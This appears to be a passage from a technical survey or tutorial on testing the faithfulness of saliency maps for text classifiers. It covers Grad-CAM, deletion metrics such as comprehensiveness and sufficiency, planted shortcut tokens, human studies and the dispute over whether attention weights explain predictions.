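Kindermans and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but the algebra is easy to extend. A shift of the input that the first layer cancels leaves all later activations and gradients as they were, so a Grad-CAM map from a later layer doesn't change. A shift at the layer that Grad-CAM itself uses can change the map. Take a text classifier that averages its last layer over all tokens and applies a linear layer. If someone adds a constant $c_k$ to channel $k$ at every token and corrects the linear layer's bias, the predictions and gradients stay the same, but the map becomes

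$$L_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_i^k + \sum_k \alpha_k c_k\Big)$$

where $A_i^k$ is the original activation of channel $k$ at token $i$ and $\alpha_k$ is the channel's averaged gradient. Every token's score moves by the same amount before the ReLU. Suppose three words score 0.6, 0.2 and −0.3. After the ReLU and division by the largest score, their colours are 1, 0.33 and 0. If the shift adds 0.6 to each, the colours are 1, 0.67 and 0.25, and if it subtracts 0.3, only the first word has any colour. The share of coloured words, which Górski and colleagues used as a metric, can therefore be one, two or three out of three for the same predictions.

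In a convolutional layer that ends in a ReLU, an output of zero means there was no match for the filter's pattern. BERT's layers don't end in a ReLU, so the zero point of a channel is partly arbitrary. Researchers can remove any constant shift by subtracting each channel's average activation over many texts before computing the map. The scores then describe how a word differs from an average token, and researchers should say so when presenting the map.

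Wang and colleagues (2020) showed that someone can make a text model's gradients misleading while leaving its predictions nearly unchanged.

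## Checking that the highlighted words affect the prediction

A heatmap can pass a randomisation test because it depends on the trained weights, yet still highlight words that made no difference to the prediction. To check for this, researchers can change the highlighted words and run the model again. This tests the measurement premise more directly than randomisation does, but it has its own problems, mostly because a text with missing words is unusual input for a language model.

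### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Deletion tests on text usually report two measures from ERASER, a benchmark that Jay DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability of the predicted class falls when the researcher removes the top-scoring words. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the researcher keeps only those words:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(c\mid x) - p(c\mid x\setminus r_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(c\mid x) - p(c\mid r_k)$$

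Here $x$ is the text, $c$ is the predicted class and $r_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring words. A good map has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero. In some later versions of sufficiency, higher values are better, so it is worth checking which version a paper uses.

Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities of "negative":

| Input | Probability |
|---|---|
| The film was not good | 0.90 |
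| The film was | 0.55 |
| not good | 0.88 |
| The not good | 0.86 |
| film was | 0.52 |

A map that highlights "not" and "good" has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. A map that highlights "film" and "was" is much worse on both measures, with scores of 0.04 and 0.38.

Both measures depend on $k$, so researchers usually compute them for several fractions of the text, such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and average the results. When a model is very confident, a word can look unimportant because removing it barely changes the probability. For example, if the log-odds of the class fall from 8 to 5, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9933. Reporting the change in log-odds as well shows the word's effect more clearly.

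A heatmap can also score well on sufficiency when the highlighted words have little effect on the prediction. A classifier that gives "negative" a probability of 0.8 for an empty text will keep that probability high whichever words remain. Comprehensiveness can understate the effect of words the model does use. If the model uses both "awful" and "dreadful" in a review, removing either may change the prediction little because the other is still there.

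### Masking tests of Grad-CAM

Hou and Castanon ran two such tests on Grad-CAM maps of RoBERTa, a 12-layer BERT-type model. In the "Revealing Game", they started with a fully masked text and uncovered the highest-scoring tokens first, so accuracy should rise quickly if the scores are good. In the "Hiding Game", they masked tokens step by step, and good scores should make accuracy fall quickly. They describe masking the least important tokens first, but a quick fall would indicate good scores only if the most important tokens were masked first.

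The table gives the area under each accuracy curve for the SST-2 film reviews and the AG News items, which cover four topics. "Decoded" Grad-CAM is the researchers' variant that traces a late layer back to words.

| Scores | SST-2, revealing (higher is better) | SST-2, hiding (lower is better) | AG News, revealing | AG News, hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM at the embeddings | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
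| Decoded Grad-CAM, best layer | 0.867 | 0.609 | 0.895 | 0.739 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.804 | 0.756 | 0.897 | 0.661 |
| Random | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |

Ordinary Grad-CAM beat random scores on all four measures, but not by much. The decoded version did considerably better, although Hou and Castanon picked its best layers by looking at these same results. On SST-2 the integrated gradients came from a larger RoBERTa model, so that comparison isn't quite fair either. On AG News they also tested Shapley values, a computationally heavy method that averages a word's effect over many subsets of the other words. Shapley values reached 0.905 and 0.567 and beat every version of Grad-CAM shown.

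Because the "Grad-CAM" in these tests skips the averaging, the results don't tell us how a map with averaged gradients would do.

### The objection that shortened texts are unnatural

A classifier trained on complete reviews has rarely or never seen an input like "The not good". If removing words changes its answer, those words may have been evidence, or the model may be handling a broken sentence badly. Hou and Castanon suspect that poor handling of broken sentences helped some of the competing methods in the Hiding Game. Those methods often gave high scores to the same tokens for several classes, which suggests that the tokens mattered more to the sentence's structure than to its topic or sentiment.

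The simplest way to control for damage to the sentence is to remove the same number of words at random and compare the drops in probability. If removing random words lowers the probability by 0.10 and removing the highlighted words lowers it by 0.35, damage to the sentence probably doesn't explain the whole difference. It could still explain part of it, since removing some words damages a sentence more than removing others.

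Another response is to replace words instead of deleting them. BERT has a [MASK] token for hidden words, but this token appears in pre-training and usually not in classifier training. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares [MASK] with the unknown-word token as replacements in LIME, a method that hides random sets of words and fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs. In one experiment where the researchers knew which words mattered, LIME found 88% of them with the unknown-word token and 62% with [MASK].

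The choice of replacement can even change which saliency method ranks first. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, removed pixels from small photographs in order of importance. Gradient × input ranked first when they replaced the pixels with the average colour, and SHAP ranked first when they used random colours. When they removed the least important pixels first, which should not change the network's output, a simple edge detector was among the best methods, although it doesn't use the network. Flat areas of colour carry little information, so a method that ranks them last does well whatever the network has learned.

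These results come from one image network, but text has an obvious equivalent. A "map" that ranks "the", "of" and "is" lowest would probably do well if the researcher removed the lowest-scoring words first. Tomsett and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods varied a lot from image to image. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking every time, the highest value was 0.48, and people who design psychological tests often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. An average over thousands of texts can therefore be quite precise even though the score of a single map means little, so a deletion test on the one sentence shown in a figure gives that figure little support.

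Researchers can also use the ROAR test ("remove and retrain"), in which they remove the highest-scoring features from every training example and train a new model on what is left, so that the shortened inputs are no longer unfamiliar. If the new model is much less accurate, the removed features carried information that the others didn't. But the test evaluates a method over a whole dataset rather than a single map, it requires a training run for each setting, and the new model may use words that the old one ignored.

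### Soft perturbation and the number of words kept

Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan proposed a softer kind of perturbation in 2024. Huang and Chan, who introduced Grad-ELLM for text generators, describe it as follows. Each token's score $s_i$, between 0 and 1, is the probability of keeping that token's embedding $\mathbf x_i$:

$$\mathbf x_i' = e_i\,\mathbf x_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(s_i)$$

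A token with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding in 80% of random draws and has it replaced with zeros in the rest. This uses the whole range of scores, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a cut-off. To test comprehensiveness, the researcher instead keeps each token's embedding with probability $1-s_i$, where $s_i$ is the token's score.

The test then measures how far the probabilities for the next token have moved. It uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If $H_0$ is the distance after setting every embedding to zero, the two scores are

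$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\,H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

NS stands for normalised sufficiency and NC for normalised comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both. Dividing by $H_0$ partly corrects for models that have a strong default answer. The objection about unnatural inputs still applies, because each draw in this formulation blanks out whole tokens, and the model wasn't trained on rows of zeros. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the perturbed inputs may differ from natural text.

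Their main criticism is that a method with higher average scores keeps more tokens. Its Soft-NS can then rise because the model receives more of the text, even if the method is no better at finding the tokens that matter. The table shows the original measures on IMDb film reviews with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. DeepLIFT compares activations with those for a reference input, and Value Zeroing blanks out tokens inside the model and measures the effect.

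| Scores | Expected tokens kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Last-layer attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores rank second on Soft-NS, ahead of six real methods, but this may be because they keep the most tokens. Grad-ELLM's first place may have the same explanation, since it keeps about three times as many tokens as most of the others.

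The correction makes every method keep the same expected share of tokens, $\pi$. It raises all the scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each map:

$$\tilde s_i = s_i^{\alpha}, \qquad \text{with } \alpha \text{ such that } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. They rank the words identically, but the first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second only 1.07. With $\pi = 0.5$, the first needs $\alpha = 1$ and the second $\alpha = 0.5$. Both then have scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and so get the same result. The corrected measures are called π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. Huang and Chan computed them for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws each, and reported the area under the curve.

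Zeros in a Grad-CAM map can limit this test. Zero raised to a positive power is still zero, so if the ReLU has set the scores of 60% of the tokens to zero, no positive $\alpha$ can keep more than 40% of the tokens. Using the scores from before the ReLU, rescaled to lie strictly between 0 and 1, avoids the problem, but the map being tested is then slightly different.

### What the corrected test found

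Huang and Chan compared Grad-ELLM with the methods in the table and with ReAGent, which replaces words using suggestions from RoBERTa. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used three classification datasets (IMDb, SST-2 and the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ) and two that required the model to write longer text.

No method ranked first on sufficiency for all three models. DeepLIFT had the best average on one, and input × gradient and plain gradients tied for first on another. On the third, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, raw attention weights came first with 0.619, against 0.593 for Grad-ELLM. Random scores came last on all three, as expected.

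Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models, but its lead is less solid than this suggests. On one of the smaller models it scored 0.919 and DeepLIFT 0.887, but the difference comes entirely from BoolQ, where scores reach 2.4. Soft-NC can exceed 1 when removing some tokens changes the output more than blanking all of them. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would average about 0.55, slightly behind DeepLIFT, attention weights and Value Zeroing. On the other small model it led DeepLIFT by 0.520 to 0.517. Grad-ELLM also had an advantage because its number of layers was tuned on these same measures.

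On the 70-billion-parameter model, random scores averaged 0.377 on comprehensiveness, better than input × gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. On the smaller models, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the tokens. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the tasks need a lot of context or because the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order.

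They also repeated the test with the attention weights frozen at their values for the original text. In the ordinary test, removing a token both deletes its content and shifts attention to the remaining tokens, so the two effects are mixed. With attention frozen, Grad-ELLM lost its lead in comprehensiveness on one of the two smaller models. A claim that a word "affects the prediction" can therefore depend on whether the test lets attention shift when the word is removed.

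Hard deletion gave yet another ranking. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Value Zeroing was best when the researchers removed the top tokens first, and DeepLIFT was best when they added them first. Grad-ELLM did better on both tests with ordinary softmax weights than with the flatter weights it normally uses. The flatter weights spread colour over more tokens, so small errors can change their order.

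### Planting a shortcut

Deletion tests show how a model's prediction changes when words are removed, but not which words it relied on in the original text. To know the important words in advance, Bastings and colleagues added invented tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", to some film reviews in the training data and made these tokens determine the label. A faithful heatmap of the resulting classifier should rank these tokens highest.

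They used three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token.** "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1.
- **Token in context.** "#0" and "#1" only count if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The shortcuts resemble ones found in real classifiers. Other researchers had found that when a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", the rest of the text has little effect on a BERT sentiment classifier's prediction. The "3" in such a rating is meaningful only together with the words around it.

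Researchers need to check that the classifier learned the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues made a test set in which every text contained a shortcut. Classifiers trained on data with shortcuts labeled at least 99.7% of these texts correctly. Classifiers trained on the original data got 50% right, so nothing else in the texts could have given away the label. Training with shortcuts lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by less than one percentage point.

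The main measure is precision. For a shortcut of k tokens, it is the share of the k top-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut. If a map ranks one token of a two-token shortcut first and the other thirteenth, the precision is 0.5. The researchers also recorded the rank of the lowest-ranked shortcut token, which is 13 in this example. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, on SST-2, IMDb and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

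| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Mean of the gradient's entries | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, from [MASK] or the unknown-word token | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 perturbations | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

For integrated gradients, the table shows the versions that use raw scores. The gradient's length clearly worked best for BERT but worked poorly for most LSTM shortcuts. Gradient × input found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM, but only 35% of the tokens when the shortcut in IMDb reviews depended on context. A method that works for one model can fail for another, or for a slightly harder shortcut in the same model.

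On BERT, taking the length of the gradient produced nearly perfect maps, while taking the mean of the same gradient produced maps that missed more than half of the planted tokens. *PromptRobust* used the length for its heatmaps, and *RoCoIns* used the mean.

Bastings and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM, but their results for gradient × input give reason for caution about one version of it, because Grad-CAM at BERT's embeddings without averaging ranks the positively scored words almost identically. Grad-CAM at later layers might do better or worse. Each of their results comes from a single trained model, and a planted token is a much clearer cue than most of what a classifier learns from real text. A map that highlights "#0" may therefore still miss an actor's name that slightly shifts the prediction. If it misses a token that decides the label on its own, though, it is unlikely to be reliable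 for subtler evidence.

### Finding one sentence in a long prompt

Text generators allow a similar test without any training. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long essay. They asked the model for the password, confirmed that it answered correctly, and computed saliency scores for the answer. They counted the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question as relevant, and the rest of the essay as irrelevant. Their hit ratio is the relevant tokens' share of the total score.

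Six existing methods did badly, and worse as the prompt grew. With Mistral 7B and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, their hit ratios (the share of the score that went to relevant text) ranged from 10% to 20%. At 10,000 tokens they ranged from 1.2% to 5.6%, while equal scores for all tokens would have given 0.7%. In one example heatmap, much of the misplaced score was on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". None of the six methods was Grad-CAM, but two used gradients. At 10,000 tokens, the gradient's length had a hit ratio of 1.2% and gradient × input had 1.8%.

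These figures make the maps look somewhat worse than they are. Only about 72 of the 10,000 tokens were relevant, so tiny scores on the others add up to a large total. The best method's hit ratio of 5.6% means the average relevant token still scored about eight times as high as the average irrelevant one. The password could therefore rank near the top of such a map. The hit ratio also rests on the assumption that the essay had no effect at all, which the researchers could have checked by replacing it with a different essay.

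Zhang and colleagues also ran a sufficiency test on real tasks, which depends on how tokens are ranked rather than on their total scores. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and checked whether the model still answered correctly. With 10% of the tokens removed, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got about 80% of the questions right with either gradient method. With only 5% left, it got about 10% right, compared with 36% for AT2, the best existing method, and 51% for the researchers' own method, which learns how much extra attention to give each token. Adding up small scores therefore does not fully explain the poor results for gradients at long lengths.

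In a heatmap of a prompt with several thousand tokens, it makes sense to add up the scores for passages as well as for words. A figure that shows only the ten brightest words can hide that nearly all of the score belongs to other words.

### Different methods, different words

If saliency methods measured the same thing accurately, they would agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six of them on AG News, using an LSTM classifier. Grad-CAM was not one of the six. They looked at the top 11 words of each map, about a quarter of an average text, and measured among other things:

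- feature agreement, the share of the 11 words that two maps have in common;
- rank agreement, the share that also have the same position in both rankings.

Plain gradients and gradient × input had a feature agreement of 0.61, so they shared six or seven of their top 11 words. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but two random rankings of 44 words would have a rank agreement of only about 0.02 and a feature agreement of 0.25. The methods agreed somewhat, but not enough for anyone to call certain words important without naming the method.

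On the overlap measure that Górski and colleagues used, a feature agreement of 0.61 corresponds to about 0.44.

Sensitivity, contribution and the effect of hiding a word are different quantities, so methods that measure them will sometimes disagree about a word without any of them being wrong. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, the name "eastwood" in a film review got the highest score from the gradient's length, a middling one from integrated gradients and the lowest from both gradient × input and LIME. A developer checking whether the classifier relied on actors' names could have found support for either answer.

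Agreement between gradient methods is also weak evidence that the highlighted words affect the prediction, because these methods share much of their calculation and can share its errors. Krishna and colleagues found that gradient methods mostly correlated better with one another than with LIME or KernelSHAP.

People seem to have no good way to choose between explanations that disagree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had often encountered such disagreements. In a separate survey, 86% of the answers about how to resolve them were either rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, or some form of "I don't know". Picking the map that looks best is also a rule of thumb, and it favours maps that seem plausible.

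### What studies with people measure

Researchers use human studies to answer other questions. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni gave participants three tasks with explanations from Grad-CAM-Text and eight other methods, two of which picked words or phrases at random. The texts were Amazon reviews and scientific abstracts from three fields, and the model had misclassified half of them.

In one task, people saw the evidence that two models had used for the same prediction and chose the more reasonable model. In another, they saw only the top three pieces of evidence and guessed the class. In the last task, they saw evidence for and against an uncertain prediction, along with the model's probabilities, and guessed the true class. Correct answers scored 1 if the person was confident and 0.5 if unsure, while wrong answers scored -1 or -0.5 respectively.

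| Task | What it measures | Grad-CAM-Text | LIME | Random phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better model | Usefulness | 0.07 / −0.03 | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.02 / −0.12 |
| Guess the predicted class from the evidence | Mainly plausibility | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.12 / 0.29 |
| Find the true class of an uncertain case | Usefulness | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.02 / −0.02 | −0.01 / 0.02 |

The number before each slash is for reviews and the one after it is for abstracts. Grad-CAM-Text was good at finding phrases that people associate with the predicted class. But these phrases hardly helped people spot the worse model or correct a doubtful prediction, and its scores on both tasks were close to those for random phrases. On reviews, it scored highest of the nine methods at helping people choose the better model, but the difference from random phrases wasn't statistically significant.

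In the guessing task, people saw only the highlighted phrases and guessed the model's answer. Grad-CAM-Text scored 0.66 on reviews the model had got wrong and 0.64 on reviews it had got right, so people guessed the model's wrong answers about as readily as its right ones. This is partly what an explanation of a wrong answer should do, but it means that convincing phrases are no sign that the answer is correct. In the uncertain cases, the score was 0.51 when the model was right and −0.42 when it was wrong, so people mostly agreed with the model.

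People's preferences also interfered with their judgments. When two explanations were of similar quality, they tended to choose the one with more pieces of evidence. Some marked down phrases that were cut in odd places, though the cuts depend on how the method selects n-grams, not on how well the classifier works.

Górski and Ramakrishna (2021), in *Explainable artificial intelligence, lawyer's perspective*, asked legal professionals to judge how accurately Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP explained a legal text classifier's predictions. Such ratings measure plausibility, because a lawyer can tell whether "medical records" is good evidence for a legal category but not whether the classifier used it. Once other tests have shown that a heatmap is faithful, lawyers can still help judge whether the model relies on legally relevant words.

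### An order for the checks

It is sensible to start with cheap tests that can rule a map out, and to involve people last.

1. Fix the map's settings and the fractions of words to remove, using texts that play no part in the final test.
2. Run the randomisation test. If the map hardly changes for a model that has learned nothing, deletion results won't rescue it.
3. Plant a shortcut and train a copy of the classifier. Include a shortcut of two tokens, since several methods found single tokens easily and then failed on pairs. For a text generator, hide a sentence in a long prompt instead.
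4. On the original classifier, measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Remove the same number of words for every method, and use at least two kinds of replacement, such as deletion and the unknown-word token.
5. Compute a map with a method of a different type, such as LIME, and report how many top words the two share. Test the words on which they disagree by removing them.
6. Run a study with people if the claim is that the maps help people. It should measure how well they do a task with the map and without it, because asking them whether they like the map only measures plausibility.

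Deletion results are hard to interpret without baselines. A drop of 0.30 after deleting the highlighted words may be large or trivial, depending on how much deleting other words lowers the probability.

| Baseline | What it means if the map does no better |
|---|---|
| Random scores, averaged over many draws | The highlighted words matter no more than any others |
| The map's own scores, shuffled among the words | The same, but with an equal number of words kept in soft tests |
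| Rarest words first | The map may only be picking out unusual words |
| Words most typical of the class in the training data | A word list would have told the reader as much |
| Length of the gradient | Grad-CAM's extra steps bring no benefit |

Suppose that removing the top 20% of words lowers the probability by 0.30 with Grad-CAM, 0.08 with random scores, 0.21 with the rarest words and 0.29 with a list of typical words. The words highlighted by Grad-CAM affect the prediction, but hardly more than those chosen by the list, which gives each word a fixed score, whatever the sentence. The map may well be faithful if the classifier mostly reacts to those typical words, but it gives no reason to think that the classifier uses anything more complex.

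The difference between 0.30 and 0.29 could also be chance. The researcher should compare the methods text by text and report an interval for the average difference. If the per-text differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, 500 texts give a standard error of about 0.013, which is too large to detect a difference of 0.01. The researcher should also report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions, because a map that works only when the model is right is of little use for finding errors.

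## Testing whether a model uses context

Randomisation tests can show that a map depends on training, and deletion tests can show that its highlighted words affect the prediction. A map could pass both tests even if the model only adds up fixed word scores and so ignores context. To find out whether a model uses context, a researcher has to check whether the effect of one word depends on another.

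### Context use as an interaction

Take two words in a sentence, such as "not" and "good", and let $f$ be the model's score for a class. Running the model on four versions of the sentence gives the interaction between the words:

$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

The interaction between "not" and "good" equals the effect of adding "good" when "not" is present, minus its effect when "not" is absent. A model that adds up fixed word scores has an interaction of 0 for every pair of words, because adding a word has the same effect whether or not the other word is present.

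Two toy models show why a single map can't establish an interaction. Let $x_1$ be 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise, and let $x_2$ be the same indicator for "good". Model A scores $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, and model B scores $x_1x_2$. For Grad-CAM, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two positions of a one-channel feature map. Each pair of map values in the table gives "not" first and "good" second.

| Words present | Score in A | Score in B | Raw map of A | Raw map of B | Displayed map of either |
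|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only "not" | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Only "good" | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| Neither | −1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | blank |

The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0 in A and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in B. Yet the models agree on nearly all the measurements a researcher would normally make. With both words present, both models output 1 and all the gradients are 1. Removing either word lowers the score to 0 in both models, so single-word deletion doesn't distinguish them either. Removing both words does, because the score is then −1 in A and 0 in B.

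The displayed maps can't distinguish A from B, even with all four inputs. In A, the average gradient is always 1. In B, the gradient for each word is the value of the other word, so the average is 1 with both words present, 0.5 with one and 0 with neither. Dividing each map by its largest value before display removes this difference. A count of coloured words, as in the legal-text study, would therefore be the same for B, which uses context, as for A, which doesn't.

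A defender of heatmaps can fairly reply that the normalisation is at fault, not Grad-CAM. When "good" appears alone, its raw score is 1 in A and 0.5 in B. Adding "not" leaves the score unchanged in A but doubles it to 1 in B, so comparing raw maps across controlled contexts can give evidence of an interaction. The contrast is sharper without the averaging. "Good" alone has a gradient of 0 in B, so gradient × activation gives it 0 there, compared with 1 in A. That difference would be visible even after normalisation, because B's map would be blank.

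The comparison is harder to interpret in a real transformer because adding "not" also changes the activations at "good". A different raw score may therefore come from the activations, the gradients or both. A researcher who has already written the controlled sentences can compute the interaction from the model's scores, with four forward passes and no map. The map is more useful earlier, for choosing which pairs of words to test.

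### Choosing the score and the replacement

An interaction depends on the scale of the score. Suppose a classifier starts from log-odds of 0 and adds 2 for "excellent" and 2 for "superb". The log-odds are 4 with both words, 2 with either word alone and 0 with neither, so the interaction is 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50, which give an interaction of −0.28. The words don't affect each other's contribution to the log-odds, but the second word raises the probability less than the first because the probability is already close to 1. Raw scores or log-odds are therefore usually better to work with.

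The interaction also depends on what replaces a missing word. For example, a classifier might average fixed word scores, with −1 for "not" and 2 for "good". It scores 0.5 for "not good", −1 for "not" alone, 2 for "good" alone and 0 for an empty text. The interaction is −0.5, but only because deleting a word changes the number of words in the average. Replacing each missing word with a neutral one that scores 0 gives 0.5, −0.5, 1 and 0, so the interaction is 0.

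### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights control how much each position draws on the others, but a change in a weight is not evidence of an interaction, because the weights must add up to 1. If two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and a third is added with equal weight, each weight drops to about 0.33, whatever the words mean.

The dispute that began in 2019 is about the broader question of whether attention weights explain predictions at all. Most of the experiments used LSTM classifiers, in which an encoder processes the text in both directions and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and the model uses that average to classify the text. Each text therefore has one attention weight per word, which is much simpler than BERT's many tables of weights.

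Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explained predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance. They compared the word rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across datasets and classes, the average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. The average correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of removing each word, ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed better with each other than with attention.

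When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect the correlation was lower with the LSTM because it mixes information from different words. Bastings and Filippova raise the same problem about attention in late layers.

Jain and Wallace also reasoned that different attention weights should give different predictions. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times, and the output often hardly changed, even where one word had received a large weight. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the prediction stayed the same. Diabetes detection in hospital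 records was an exception, because changing the weights of positive cases did change the output. They attribute this to a few words that are strong evidence of the diagnosis.

A model that uses context heavily could produce the same results. If the encoder has already encoded the label "negative" in all the hidden states, it makes little difference which of them the attention layer selects. Shuffling the weights of a late attention layer therefore can't show that the model ignored context, because the encoder may already have combined information from different words.

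Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention weights identify the important inputs to the attention layer, rather than the important words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran the rest of the model. Their classifiers predicted the topics of questions and the star ratings of reviews. In the main models, the final attention layer weighed whole sentences.

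Removing the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. The researchers then tried several rankings of the weights, removing weights one at a time in ranked order until the class changed. If attention identified what mattered, the class should change after few removals when weights are ranked by attention.

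Ranking attention weights by the gradient with respect to each weight usually worked better than ranking them by size. In each of the 16 models whose encoder mixes neighbouring inputs, texts where the gradient ranking changed the class sooner outnumbered texts where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Multiplying each weight by its gradient often worked slightly better than using the gradient alone. In models without such an encoder, ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradient, or better. Models with recurrent encoders needed far more removals before the class changed than models whose encoders combine only nearby words, which again suggests that recurrent encoders spread information across positions.

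### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their search for alternative attention weights. A trained model computes these weights with a component trained together with the rest of the model, but the search chose new weights freely and separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide one explanation without being the only one.

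They first tested whether the classifiers needed learned attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. They compared the versions by F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, but by less than 0.01 on two news datasets. If a model does equally well without learned attention, finding other weights that give the same prediction proves little, so they dropped the news datasets.

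Next, they trained eight models from different random starts to measure how much attention weights vary from the random start alone. The weights were fairly stable on SST-2-style film-review sentences but varied a lot on negative diabetes cases, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those cases less surprising.

In another experiment, they passed the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately and averages the results with those weights. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help this network. The researchers also trained complete adversarial models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights, and tested those weights the same way. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores.

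| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than equal weights on every dataset, and much more useful than the adversarial weights on every dataset except anaemia. So training had put information about the words into the weights. But some adversarial models with quite different weights matched the original models' F1, and the adversarial models' predictions differed from the originals' by an average of only 0.014 to 0.036. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore advise caution about treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction, but defend its use for plausible explanations.

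Neither side tested for an interaction. The simple network in the reply handles words separately, so its good scores show that the LSTM's weights pick out useful words, but not how the LSTM combined them. Large weights on "not" and "good" would be useful whether the LSTM added their effects, like model A, or multiplied them, like model B.

### What this implies for attention multiplied by gradients

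The case against raw attention applies only partly to methods such as Grad-SAM, which multiply attention weights by gradients. Serrano and Smith's results favour the product over attention alone, as *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) also notes. However, they tested the product on one attention layer, whereas Grad-SAM adds up scores from every layer of BERT. They also tested it on hidden states that already mixed information from several words, and a good ranking of those states isn't necessarily a good ranking of words.

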